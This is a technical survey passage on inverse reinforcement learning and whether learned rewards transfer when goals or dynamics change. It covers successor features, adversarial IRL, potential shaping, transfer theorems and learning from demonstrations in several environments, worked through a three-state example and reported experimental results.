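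PsiPhi-Learning can work even when the demonstrations are irrelevant to the learner's goal. In a motorway simulation where the other cars stood still, it did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while imitation methods did very badly. It could ignore the other cars' behaviour because the candidates it chose from also included its own successor features. This comparison used three runs.

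### Goals that the features can't express

CoinGrid was a favourable case because weighted sums of the learned features could express a preference for any colour. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls the choice of features a "critical bottleneck". *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice when the features can't express the new reward, which is to use the best linear approximation.

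If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, least squares recovers it exactly, and *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* notes that the corresponding pre-trained policy is then optimal. Otherwise, the weights it finds depend on how often each state appears in the sample. For example, suppose the three-state world has its third exit again, and the features are "green", which is true of Goal and Swamp, and "at Trap". The new reward is 1 at Goal, −1 at Swamp and 0 at Trap. If the sample contains three visits to Swamp for each visit to Goal, least squares gives green a weight of −0.5. The agent then avoids both green states and goes to Trap, where it earns 0 instead of the 9 it could earn by going to Goal.

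Shaping that is harmless for the experts' goals can also make features inferred from demonstrations useless for a new task. For example, ITD could explain a Goal-seeking expert and a Trap-seeking expert with features that respond only to the choice of exit and are zero in Goal and Trap, as in solution B. If a new task then gave a reward of 1 per step in Trap and none at Start, regression would set both weights to zero. PsiPhi-Learning reduces this risk by also fitting the features to the learner's own rewards.

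More features help, but no fixed number is enough for every goal in a continuous environment. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact forward–backward model needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, its estimate of the optimal values is arbitrarily far off for some rewards. This result concerns the worst-case reward, and performance can still improve in practice. Their variant predicts the future of one fixed policy and improves on that policy once for each new reward, much as GPI does with a single expert. Across ten simulated domains, it performed 24% better on average than earlier methods on new rewards without further training.

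*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* tried to measure how much performance suffers when the features cannot fully express the reward, by adding a growing component they could not express to an existing reward. On some tasks, an agent that had to gather its own rewarded data seemed to suffer slightly more than one given independently collected data, probably because it uses the linear model twice, to decide where to look and to interpret what it finds. The CoinGrid agent does the same. But the paper's results were noisy, and the added component also changed the overall size of the rewards, which makes the scores hard to compare.

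One remedy is to let the features depend on the task. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes a method that first computes a coarse task vector from fixed features, then uses it to select more specialised features, from which it computes a finer task vector. The rewards the model represents exactly no longer have to form a flat, d-dimensional set. With two levels, the encoding can in principle be any function of the reward.

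### Policies learned from narrow data

Even when φ can express the new reward, the learner needs accurate successor features for actions that the experts seldom took. The corridor agent that avoided both coins relied on accurate predictions of what would follow a step in the wrong direction, but demonstrations from competent experts contain few such steps.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. They learned successor features from recordings of a rolling task, then changed the reward to one for walking and let the robot practise. Features learned from an agent's whole training history, including its early failures, adapted better than features learned from a trained expert's behaviour. This is a difficulty for IRL, where expert data is preferred.

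One method trains several networks from different starting points and judges each action by the lowest of their value estimates. It also replaces the weighted sum ψ·w with a neural network that takes ψ as input. When a robot arm trained to close a drawer had to open it instead, this method reached a return of about 2,280, compared with 810 and 400 for two competitors. In the tests with the largest changes of goal, however, it still adapted less well from expert data than from other kinds of data.

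Scarce data can also make a learner overestimate the value of its actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained forward–backward models on recordings from a maze and found that the predicted values rose as the recordings became fewer and less varied. GPI is especially vulnerable to such errors because it chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

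## Reusing the reward when the dynamics change

If the effects of actions change but the goal stays the same, the learner depends entirely on the expert's reward, which it wouldn't need if it had a new goal. A reward that perfectly explains the expert's behaviour can still lead the learner to choose the wrong actions under the new dynamics.

### Two rewards that fit the expert and then fail

In the three-state world, one such reward is −9 for going right at Start and 0 for everything else. Going left is then worth 9 more than going right, as it is under the true reward, so even a soft-optimal expert would behave exactly as observed. This reward is the true reward with potential shaping, using the states' true values as potentials (9 for Start, 10 for Goal and 0 for Trap). If the exits are swapped, going right leads to Goal but is still penalized, so the agent goes left into Trap and gets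 a true return of 0 instead of 9.

Shaping causes this problem only because the reward ties it to an action. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the state the agent reaches. If the learner had stored the −9 as a penalty for moving from Start to Trap, the penalty would have applied to the left exit once that exit led to Trap, and the agent would have gone right. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping in this form preserves the ranking of policies under any dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. But in the original world, going right and moving to Trap always happen together, so the demonstrations can't show whether the penalty is for the action or for the move to Trap.

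A reward that ignores actions can fail too. The reward (5, 1, 0), for Start, Goal and Trap, still works after the swap, but as described earlier, an agent with this reward never leaves Start if it can stay there. The original expert could not stay at Start, so its behaviour doesn't show what a step there is worth.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn rewards that survive a change of dynamics. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert:

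D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) ).

The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so it maximises f plus a bonus for randomness. Ideally, training ends with the policy matching the expert and the discriminator outputting 1/2 everywhere, in which case f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Without further restrictions, this f is not useful as a reward after the exits are swapped.

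AIRL avoids this by building f from two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g depends only on the state, so it can't penalise going right, but h can represent the shaping. After training, the user discards h and keeps g as the reward. In the three-state world, f should be about 0 for going left, −9 for going right, and 0 at Goal and Trap. Both g = (0, 1, 0) with h = (9, 10, 0) and g = (5, 1, 0) with h = (14, 10, 0) produce these values, so f doesn't determine g.

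Fu and colleagues rule out such alternatives with a condition on the dynamics, which they call decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both of them in one step from some common state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

To see why this helps, suppose that two state-only rewards explain the same soft-optimal expert and differ by b(s). If each action has only one possible outcome, the shaping theorem implies that b(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every action. Since b(s) doesn't depend on the action, all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same potential. The links extend this equality to every state, so Φ and b are both constant. Therefore, if the true reward depends only on the state, g equals it up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy in a task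 that never ends.

The three-state world does not meet the condition. Start leads to both Goal and Trap, linking them, but no state leads to Start. Start's potential can therefore take any value, and a potential of −5 gives the reward (5, 1, 0). If the expert had been able to stay at Start, Start would have led to all three states and the condition would have held. An expert with the reward (5, 1, 0) would then have stayed, so seeing the real expert leave would have ruled out that reward. The option to stay must exist when the demonstrations are recorded, because adding it afterwards exposes the error in the recovered reward.

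Fu and colleagues go too far when they also state the converse, that a reward robust to all dynamics must depend on the state alone, because shaping tied to the actual next state is robust as well. A state-only reward also can't represent some preferences, such as a dislike of effort. In an imitation test on HalfCheetah with unchanged dynamics, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward over states and actions and 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,811 for the expert.

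### The maze and the ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but the reward it learned over states and actions contained shaping.

They then ran two harder transfer tests. In one, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The expert went round the left side of a wall, but the test maze blocked that route, so the agent had to go round the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and in the test its two front legs were shrunken and disabled. For each IRL method, a new agent trained on the learned reward in the changed environment. The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that judges whole trajectories, and a policy learned with GAIL and reused unchanged. The scores are average returns over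 five runs.

| What the agent used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state–action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state–action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. The state–action reward did about as badly as the copied policy, because it rewarded the agent for taking the old, blocked route. In the ant task, the agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, which no other method achieved, but its return was only 41% of what the true reward produced.

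GAN-GCL's state-only reward failed in both tests, so leaving out actions does not by itself make a reward transfer. Fu and colleagues say that GAN-GCL learned poorly even in the original environments.

### Disputes about AIRL

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this success. Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, described earlier, also used a state-only AIRL reward, and new agents trained on it did far worse than AIRL's own policy. Fu and colleagues had warned of a likely cause, which is that the reward network can forget what it learned about earlier, worse behaviour as the policy improves. A new agent starts with such behaviour. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

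Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL also affects how well the reward transfers. Several groups had replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from less experience, and had reported poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that SAC improved AIRL's imitation but worsened the reward it learned. They got good results by learning the reward with another algorithm, PPO, and then using SAC to train the new agent. In all five tests (three pairs of mazes, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice the usual length), the new agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred badly. The results also held for six different snapshots of the reward in each kind of environment.

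They argue that SAC adds a bonus for randomness that the expert did not have, so the learned reward includes a compensating term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But this term is zero for an expert that always takes a single best action, and it doesn't arise if the expert values randomness in the same way as SAC. The experiments are more convincing than this explanation. Alternatively, SAC may have improved so quickly that the discriminator was trained on too little bad behaviour.

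Researchers also disagree about the condition on the dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020), a later method that also learns state-only rewards, adopts decomposability and calls it "mild" because all its test environments satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can read as a three-state world where the only action at Start leaves the agent there or moves it to Goal or Trap, each with probability 1/3. All three states are linked, but the agent reveals nothing about its reward because it has no choices. The proof fails because, when outcomes are random, comparing actions constrains only the average potential of the next states.

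Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, which requires the rank of P − I to be one less than the number of states, where P is the expert's transition matrix. This doesn't solve the problem, because the condition holds when a conveyor belt carries an agent round a loop of three states, and that agent has no choices either. The condition also rules out the three-state world with the option to stay at Start, even though a soft-optimal expert's behaviour there does determine a state-only reward up to a constant. Both errors arise because P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't preserve the comparison between them.

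### Why no guarantee covers every reward

Without a restriction such as state-only rewards, a reward that explains the expert's behaviour may not transfer to new dynamics. Skalse and Abate consider rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and experts that are optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising. They prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old in any way, the rewards that explain the expert don't all lead to the same optimal policies in the new environment. They also prove a stronger result using their STARC distance, which has a maximum of 1. For any expert, two rewards that explain its behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment, even if the dynamics have changed only slightly and in only one state.

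The following example shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose the right exit leads to Goal or Trap with equal probability, so that going left is worth 9 and going right is worth 4.5. Suppose the learned reward also includes 1,000 for reaching Goal through the right exit and −1,000 for reaching Trap through it. These additions average zero, so they don't change the expert's behavior. If the probability of reaching Goal then rises to 51%, the additions average 20, and the learned reward makes going right worth 24.6. The agent therefore goes right, even though the true value of doing so is only 4.6 and going left is still worth 9. Reversing the signs of the two additions gives another reward that fits the expert equally well but makes the agent avoid the right exit.

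Skalse and Abate prove the same two results for a change of discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. Consider a reward of −90 for going right, 10 for each step in Trap, and 1 for each step at Goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards in Trap add up to 90 from Start, so going right is worth 0, as it should be. With a discount factor of 0.91, they add up to 101.1. Going right is now worth 11.1 and going left 10.1, so an agent slightly more patient than the expert goes to Trap. Unlike the observer in the earlier example, the observer here was right about the expert's discount factor.

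### Approximate transfer to similar dynamics

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) require less than identical optimal policies. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under each of those dynamics, the optimal policy for the learned reward achieves a return within ε of the maximum, with both returns measured by the expert's true reward. The returns include the bonus for randomness because their agents are soft-optimal or use a similar penalty on certainty.

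Their theorem for a single expert says that a reward learned under dynamics P₀ is ε-transferable to dynamics P with

ε = (2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ }.

Here ε̂ is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward in the expert's own environment. It measures the error from having a limited number of demonstrations. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards in the set the learner searches, and θ is an angle that measures how much the dynamics have changed. The constants η and σ describe how strongly the agents' behaviour responds to a change in reward.

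The shaping rewards of an environment form a flat set, and changing the dynamics tilts this set by the angle θ. The learned reward may differ from the true one by a shaping reward of length up to D, which had no effect on behaviour in the old environment. In the new environment, a part of this difference, of length at most D sin θ, can affect behaviour. The loss grows with the square of this length, because a small error in the reward moves the agent only slightly away from the best policy, where returns change little.

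Similar dynamics have a small angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

sin θ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × √(number of states / number of actions) × ‖P − P₀‖,

where the last factor is the size of the difference between the two tables of transition probabilities. The first factor is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so with a longer horizon the dynamics have to be much more alike for the guarantee to be useful.

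The learned reward that penalises going right by 9 still leads to the correct choice under some changes in the dynamics, but not all. Suppose each exit sends the agent to the wrong place with probability q. The true advantage of going left is 9(1 − 2q), which is 8.1 when q is 5%, zero when q is 50%, and −9 when the exits are completely swapped. The learned reward gives left an advantage of 9 whatever q is. An agent using it therefore chooses correctly while q is below 50%, even though the reward is wrong.

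### Why the theorems agree

These theorems seem to conflict because one shows that reusing the reward can be disastrous after any change in the dynamics, while the other guarantees that it is safe after small changes. The main difference is that Skalse and Abate's theorems lack the limit D on the rewards that the learner considers.

A reward of 90 for going right, −10 for each step in Trap and 1 for each step at Goal also explains the expert, because the first two terms cancel exactly in the original world. If the exits fail 5% of the time, those terms no longer cancel. Going left is then worth 4.05 under this reward and going right 4.95, so the agent goes right and loses 8.1 in true return. If the exits failed only 1% of the time, the agent would still go left under this reward, but not under one with the first two terms about five times as large. However small the chance of failure, some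 reward that explains the expert has terms large enough to make the agent go right.

But if every reward must lie between −10 and 10, no state-action reward that explains the expert can reverse the choice unless the exits fail more than about 15% of the time. More generally, for any fixed limit on the rewards, a small enough change in the dynamics cannot reverse the choice.

The results also measure failure differently. STARC distances ignore the overall size of a reward, so two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are as far apart as possible even if the best and worst policies differ only slightly. The definition of ε-transferability gives such a mistake little weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider only rewards over states and actions, which excludes the gamble with 1,000 and −1,000, but large shaping rewards can do the same damage, as the previous example shows.

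The two sides agree about exact transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a reward learned from one expert can't transfer exactly to all the dynamics near the expert's own, unless the learner restricts the rewards it considers. Their later theorem also has demanding conditions. Every state must have some minimum probability of being visited under every policy, which they suggest ensuring by varying where the agent starts. With the usual entropy bonus, σ can shrink exponentially as the horizon grows, so the guarantee may require an extremely small ε̂. This requirement gets harder to satisfy as the expert becomes more deterministic. The theorem gives a reason to expect rewards to transfer between similar environments, but it won't often provide a useful numerical guarantee.

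### What a successor-feature method can carry over

When the dynamics change, a learner can keep the recovered reward φ·w but has to re-estimate the successor features ψ by acting in the new environment and using TD learning. It then chooses actions by their values ψ·w and keeps updating ψ as its policy changes. The learner doesn't need to be given rewards, but any error in φ·w will affect the new policy.

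ITD and IQ-Learn are poorly suited to new dynamics because their rewards can contain shaping that depends on the old dynamics. ITD's φ can therefore penalise the action of going right, and even the best estimate of w won't remove the penalty. BASIS should in principle do better, because its training on known rewards limits such shaping. If φ depended only on the state, no method could penalise an action itself, but the learner could still overvalue Start if the expert had no choice about going there.

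Successor Feature Matching leaves no reward to reuse, but a learner could keep the expert's average successor features as a target. With state features, this would work after the exits are swapped, because the learner can reach the target of (1, 9, 0) by going right. This approach would work less well in Fu and colleagues' maze if the features recorded the agent's position, since the target would include places along the blocked route.

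The experiments described earlier with ITD, BASIS, Successor Feature Matching and SR-Reward all keep the dynamics fixed, so they don't test whether φ·w carries over when the dynamics change. There is very little direct evidence that it does. The closest thing to a test comes from work on a related problem, in which the dynamics vary and the learner can't observe how they vary.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

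A person picking fruit can feel whether it is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch might have to inspect the fruit from all sides, which the person never needed to demonstrate. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study such mismatches in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*. In their model, the dynamics are determined by a context θ that the expert knows but the learner doesn't. The reward is the same in every context.

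The method gives the successor features an extra input for the context, so that

Q(s, a, θ) = ψ(s, a, θ)·w.

The weights w are shared, which directly applies the idea that ψ changes with the dynamics and w does not. The learner practises in a simulator that provides varied contexts but no rewards. It infers the likely context of each expert recording and fits w assuming that the expert is soft-optimal. Each update moves w towards the successor features of the expert's action and away from the average successor features of the actions the model predicts. A second term pulls w towards a prior guess. Finally, the learner trains a policy that accounts for its uncertainty about θ.

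One test had two contexts, one of which occurred 90% of the time. The expert wanted to reach a rewarding state and preferred a route with no penalty to one with a penalty of 1, but the penalty-free route was not always available. A learner that ignored the context could not recover this preference, and agents trained on its reward failed to take the penalty-free route even when it was available. When the learner took the context into account, it ranked the important states correctly, and agents trained on its reward did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

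This is encouraging evidence that the same w can work under different dynamics. But the demonstrations came from both contexts, and the agents were tested in the same two. Vuorio and colleagues also gave the learner the correct probabilities for θ instead of making it learn them. The experiment didn't test dynamics absent from both the demonstrations and the simulator.

Their other experiments show the limits of learning from demonstrations. In one, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the gold's door gives 10, and listening first gives −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. A learner that copies the expert's choice of doors without knowing where the tiger is opens one at random, for an average return of about −45. With perfect hearing, listening once and then opening the correct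 door would earn about 9.

The expert had no need to listen, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward for listening. Vuorio and colleagues therefore ask the user to specify which states are safe for exploring and to set the reward for those states as a fraction k of the maximum reward. In the experiments, listening gave the right answer 85% of the time. Agents listened too little when k was too low, and they listened more and found the gold more often as k rose towards 1. At k = 1, however, they kept listening and never opened a door, much as an agent with the reward (5, 1, 0) never leaves Start.

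The same pattern appeared in a larger version, a maze that the agent saw as an image. With a moderate k, agents explored about as much as those trained on a hand-written reward. Without any prior on the penalty for exploring, they chose the first door at random. The user had to specify how much exploring was worthwhile, because the recovered reward only specified what to look for.

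## Demonstrations from several environments

Many rewards can explain an expert's behavior in one environment, and some of them lead to the wrong behavior when the dynamics change. If the observer also sees the expert pursue the same goal under other dynamics, it can rule out any reward that doesn't fit the demonstrations from every environment.

### What the overlap rules out

Suppose the expert in the three-state world has the true reward and a temperature of 1, and the observer allows any reward that depends on the state and action. There are four unknowns: L and R for going left and right at Start, and G and T for each step in Goal and Trap. In the original world, the expert's choices reveal one equation:

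(L − R) + 9(G − T) = 9.

The misleading reward of −9 for going right and 0 for everything else satisfies it. If someone swaps the exits and the same expert demonstrates again, its choices reveal a second equation:

−(L − R) + 9(G − T) = 9.

The misleading reward gives −9 on the left-hand side, so it no longer fits. Adding the equations gives G − T = 1, and subtracting them gives L = R. The observer now knows that the expert cares where it ends up and has no preference between the exits.

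The reward (5, 1, 0) still fits both worlds. A third environment, where going right returns the agent to Start, rules it out because an agent with that reward would keep going right forever. The three environments determine all four rewards up to a shared constant.

This works only if the expert is the same each time. If it were less careful in the swapped world, with a temperature of 2, the second equation would have 4.5 on the right. An observer who still assumed a temperature of 1 would find G − T = 0.75 and L − R = 2.25, and conclude that the expert likes going left for its own sake.

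### The rank condition

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when two environments are enough. Since the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert differ only by potential shaping, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the only shaping rewards they share are the constant ones. As a formula, the condition is

rank [ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2|S| − 1,

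where |S| is the number of states. P⁰ and P¹ are the two tables of transition probabilities, with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. E has the same shape, with a 1 in the column of the row's own state and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying E − γP by a list of potentials gives a shaping reward, so the columns of each half generate all the shaping rewards of one environment. The rank is the number of independent columns. It can't reach 2|S|, because both halves generate the constant rewards, and it falls further if they have anything else in common.

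Two environments can't satisfy this condition in the three-state world, because it requires a rank of 5. There are only four combinations of state and action, so the rank is at most 4. Any two of the three environments above leave an extra free direction, but all three together remove it.

### When the wrong reward almost fits

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it guarantees little when the number of demonstrations is limited. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert receives a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1.

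In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75, so the expert can't influence where it goes and chooses at random. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, the expert's choice in state 0, the only one that matters, changes its expected return by about 0.009, and it picks action 0 there 49.8% of the time. Under the negated reward, which is −1 in state 1, it would do so 50.2% of the time. An observer would need to see about 190,000 choices in state 0 to be 97.5% sure which action the expert prefers.

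An observer who settles on the negated reward has a perfect fit in the first environment and a nearly perfect one in the second. Now consider a third environment in which action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, and every other choice leads to state 1 for good. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 on 79% of its steps there, while one with the negated reward leaves on only 4%. If runs are equally likely to begin in either state, the average loss is 4.81. (The paper's printed definition of this environment puts the special action in state 1, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. Its figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

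### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. They use principal angles, which describe how the flat sets of shaping rewards in the two environments are tilted relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

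The first principal angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant rewards. The second, θ₂, measures how close the sets are to sharing another direction, and it is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, θ₂ is only about 0.37 degrees.

Their theorem for two experts says that if both experts fall short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to any dynamics at all, with

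ε = ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ).

The constants η and σ have the same meaning as in the theorem for one expert. The angle matters because each environment limits the learned reward to a strip around its set of fitting rewards, as wide as the error in the demonstrations allows, and the learned reward must lie where the strips cross. Strips at right angles overlap in a small square, but strips that are almost parallel overlap in a long, thin diamond whose far corners can be a long way from the true reward. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2 for a right angle, about 130 for 10 degrees, and about 98,000 for the two-state example.

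The other constants are much worse. With two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and the same discount factor and temperature as before, the explicit bound multiplies ε̂ by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸, even when the angle is 90 degrees. Replacing the usual entropy bonus with Tsallis entropy removes an exponential dependence on the horizon but still leaves a factor of about 3.5 × 10¹². No realistic number of demonstrations could make ε̂ small enough to offset either factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their constants as worst-case values that later work may improve. In practice, the theorem is a reason to look for a large θ₂.

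For more than two experts, they apply the theorem to the pair with the largest angle, which can ignore much of the information the experts provide together. In the three-state world, every pair has θ₂ = 0, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the three environments together determine the reward.

### Wind from two directions

Their algorithm for learning one reward from several experts is closely related to Successor Feature Matching. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current reward in every environment and uses the discounted visits to compute a witness for each environment. It then adds all the witnesses, scaled by a small step size, to the shared reward. After the last round, it returns the average of the shared rewards from all rounds. Unlike a single witness, this average doesn't become zero once the learner matches the expert.

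Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further than intended. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind strength β, which is the probability of a push, was the same for both. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations, repeating each setting 10 times with fresh data. They then used the learned reward in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rotated action effects.

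Stronger wind increased the angle θ₂. As θ₂ grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one, and the policies it produced came closer to optimal in both new environments. This supports the theorem's main prediction, that greater contrast between environments gives a more transferable reward. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's constants, and the experts were simulated to fit the model exactly.

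### Choosing the next environment

In many laboratories, it is easier to change the environment than to get more of an expert's time. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose, from a fixed list, the environment for the expert's next demonstration. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, φ·w, and the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature.

Their measure of information comes from the soft-optimal value, which is the highest return an agent can get with weights w, including the bonus for randomness. The slope of this value with respect to w is the optimal agent's expected feature counts, and its curvature is the rate at which those counts change with w. The curvature equals the squared feature advantage described earlier, summed along the expert's trajectories and divided by the temperature, so it is zero in the directions where demonstrations from an environment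 can't identify w.

In the three-state world with a weight for each state and action, demonstrations in the original environment give information only about (L − R) + 9(G − T). A single demonstration in the swapped world would add information about −(L − R) + 9(G − T), which even a hundred more in the original environment could not provide. For each environment, the method finds the direction in which a new demonstration would add the most information relative to the information already collected. It then queries the environment with the highest ratio.

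The curvature depends on the unknown w, so the method begins with a warm-up phase that cycles through all the environments. In the active phase that follows, it uses its current estimate of w. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the active phase is long enough, the worst loss over the listed environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving the loss therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis. The rate depends on the number of directions to be learned rather than the number of environments, although a longer list lengthens the warm-up.

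An environment outside the list may add an error that no number of demonstrations can reduce. For example, if the list contained only the original and swapped worlds, the learner could not determine the reward for a step at Start, and its learned reward might fail wherever the agent can wait.

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and saw 100 demonstrations, one at a time. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" lists, all the environments differed from one another about equally, while the "unevenly diverse" lists mixed similar environments with unusual ones.

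| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design, an earlier active method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the environments were evenly diverse, seeing several of them mattered far more than actively choosing which ones to see. Active choice helped mainly when some environments were redundant. In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, contrary to the usual argument for IRL.

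In the second set of experiments, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but its theorem doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up, which used a third of the budget, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. It also differed slightly from the method in the theorem, because the required warm-up length depends on unknown quantities and can't be calculated.

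The learner often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. A person might instead give up, or try harder along the walls, and the learner would misread either response as a preference. The method also has to solve every environment on the list exactly. Villin and colleagues leave neural networks and larger problems to future work.

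### Rewards learned across task instances

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) applied the same idea to simulated robots. An encoder network compresses the states from two or more versions of a task into one shared set of abstract states, and a separate decoder for each version reconstructs its original states. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's abstract states from the learner's, and a small reward network, whose output depends only on the abstract state, learns from the discriminator.

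In one test, the reward was learned from two source tasks, HalfCheetah running with its rear leg disabled and with its front leg disabled, with 50 demonstrations of each. New agents then trained on the frozen reward in the target task, HalfCheetah with both legs working. The table compares this reward with rewards learned from one source task.

| Reward learned from | Return, rear disabled | Return, front disabled | Return, both working |
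|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-disabled task only | 4,867 | 533 | 3,159 |
| Front-disabled task only | 832 | 5,319 | 3,352 |
| Both source tasks | 4,404 | 4,359 | 5,835 |
| Expert in each task | 5,052 | 5,499 | 6,420 |

Adding demonstrations from a second environment slightly lowered the return on the tasks the reward was learned from, but raised the return on the target task from about half of the expert's to 91%. The best of three competing methods reached a return of 4,513. On the four-legged ant, with new pairs of legs disabled, the reward led to 87% and 88% of the expert's return. The abstract states were most sensitive to forward speed, which suggests that the encoder had found what the tasks had in common.

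The success depended on settings that a user might not find. One parameter controls how smooth the discriminator must be. Reducing it from 10 to 1 improved the return on both source tasks but lowered the target return from 5,835 to 3,228. Without the target's true reward, a user would have to choose the setting based on the source tasks, and so would have picked the worse value for the target.

The source environments must also cover what the target requires. In one test, leg 0 was disabled in both source ants, along with leg 1 in one and leg 3 in the other, but it was the only working leg in the target. New agents scored 152, compared with the expert's 1,655, and the competing methods did no better. Adjusting the encoder with a single demonstration from the target raised the score to 1,397.

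Gui and Doshi also tried Successor Feature Matching with their abstract states as base features. It matched their method on the source tasks but scored only 72 and 53 on the two ant targets. They did not retrain the successor features on those targets, so the test provides little evidence about whether the base features themselves could transfer.

A harder test moved from feeding a person with a robot arm to scratching an itch, which also changed the goal. With an added bonus for reaching the new goal, the agent scored −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2. Without the bonus it scored −20.1, slightly worse than a competitor, so the learned reward did not specify the new task on its own. *ConTraIRL* (2026) addresses changes in both dynamics and goal by encoding each separately, so that a learner can handle new combinations of the two.

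### Help from tasks with other goals

Demonstrations of the same goal in several environments may be hard to find, while demonstrations of related tasks are plentiful. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) combine a few demonstrations of a new task with many demonstrations of other tasks. Each task has its own reward, so the demonstrations can't be used to narrow down a shared set of possible rewards. The demonstrations of other tasks instead help the learner recognise expert behaviour.

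The reward has two parts:

r(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[ p(s) − p(s′) ].

The discriminator d takes a demonstration of a task as input and predicts whether an action is what an expert at that task would do. The function p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state, so the second part rewards the agent for getting closer. If p is fixed, this part is potential shaping, apart from a small difference due to discounting.

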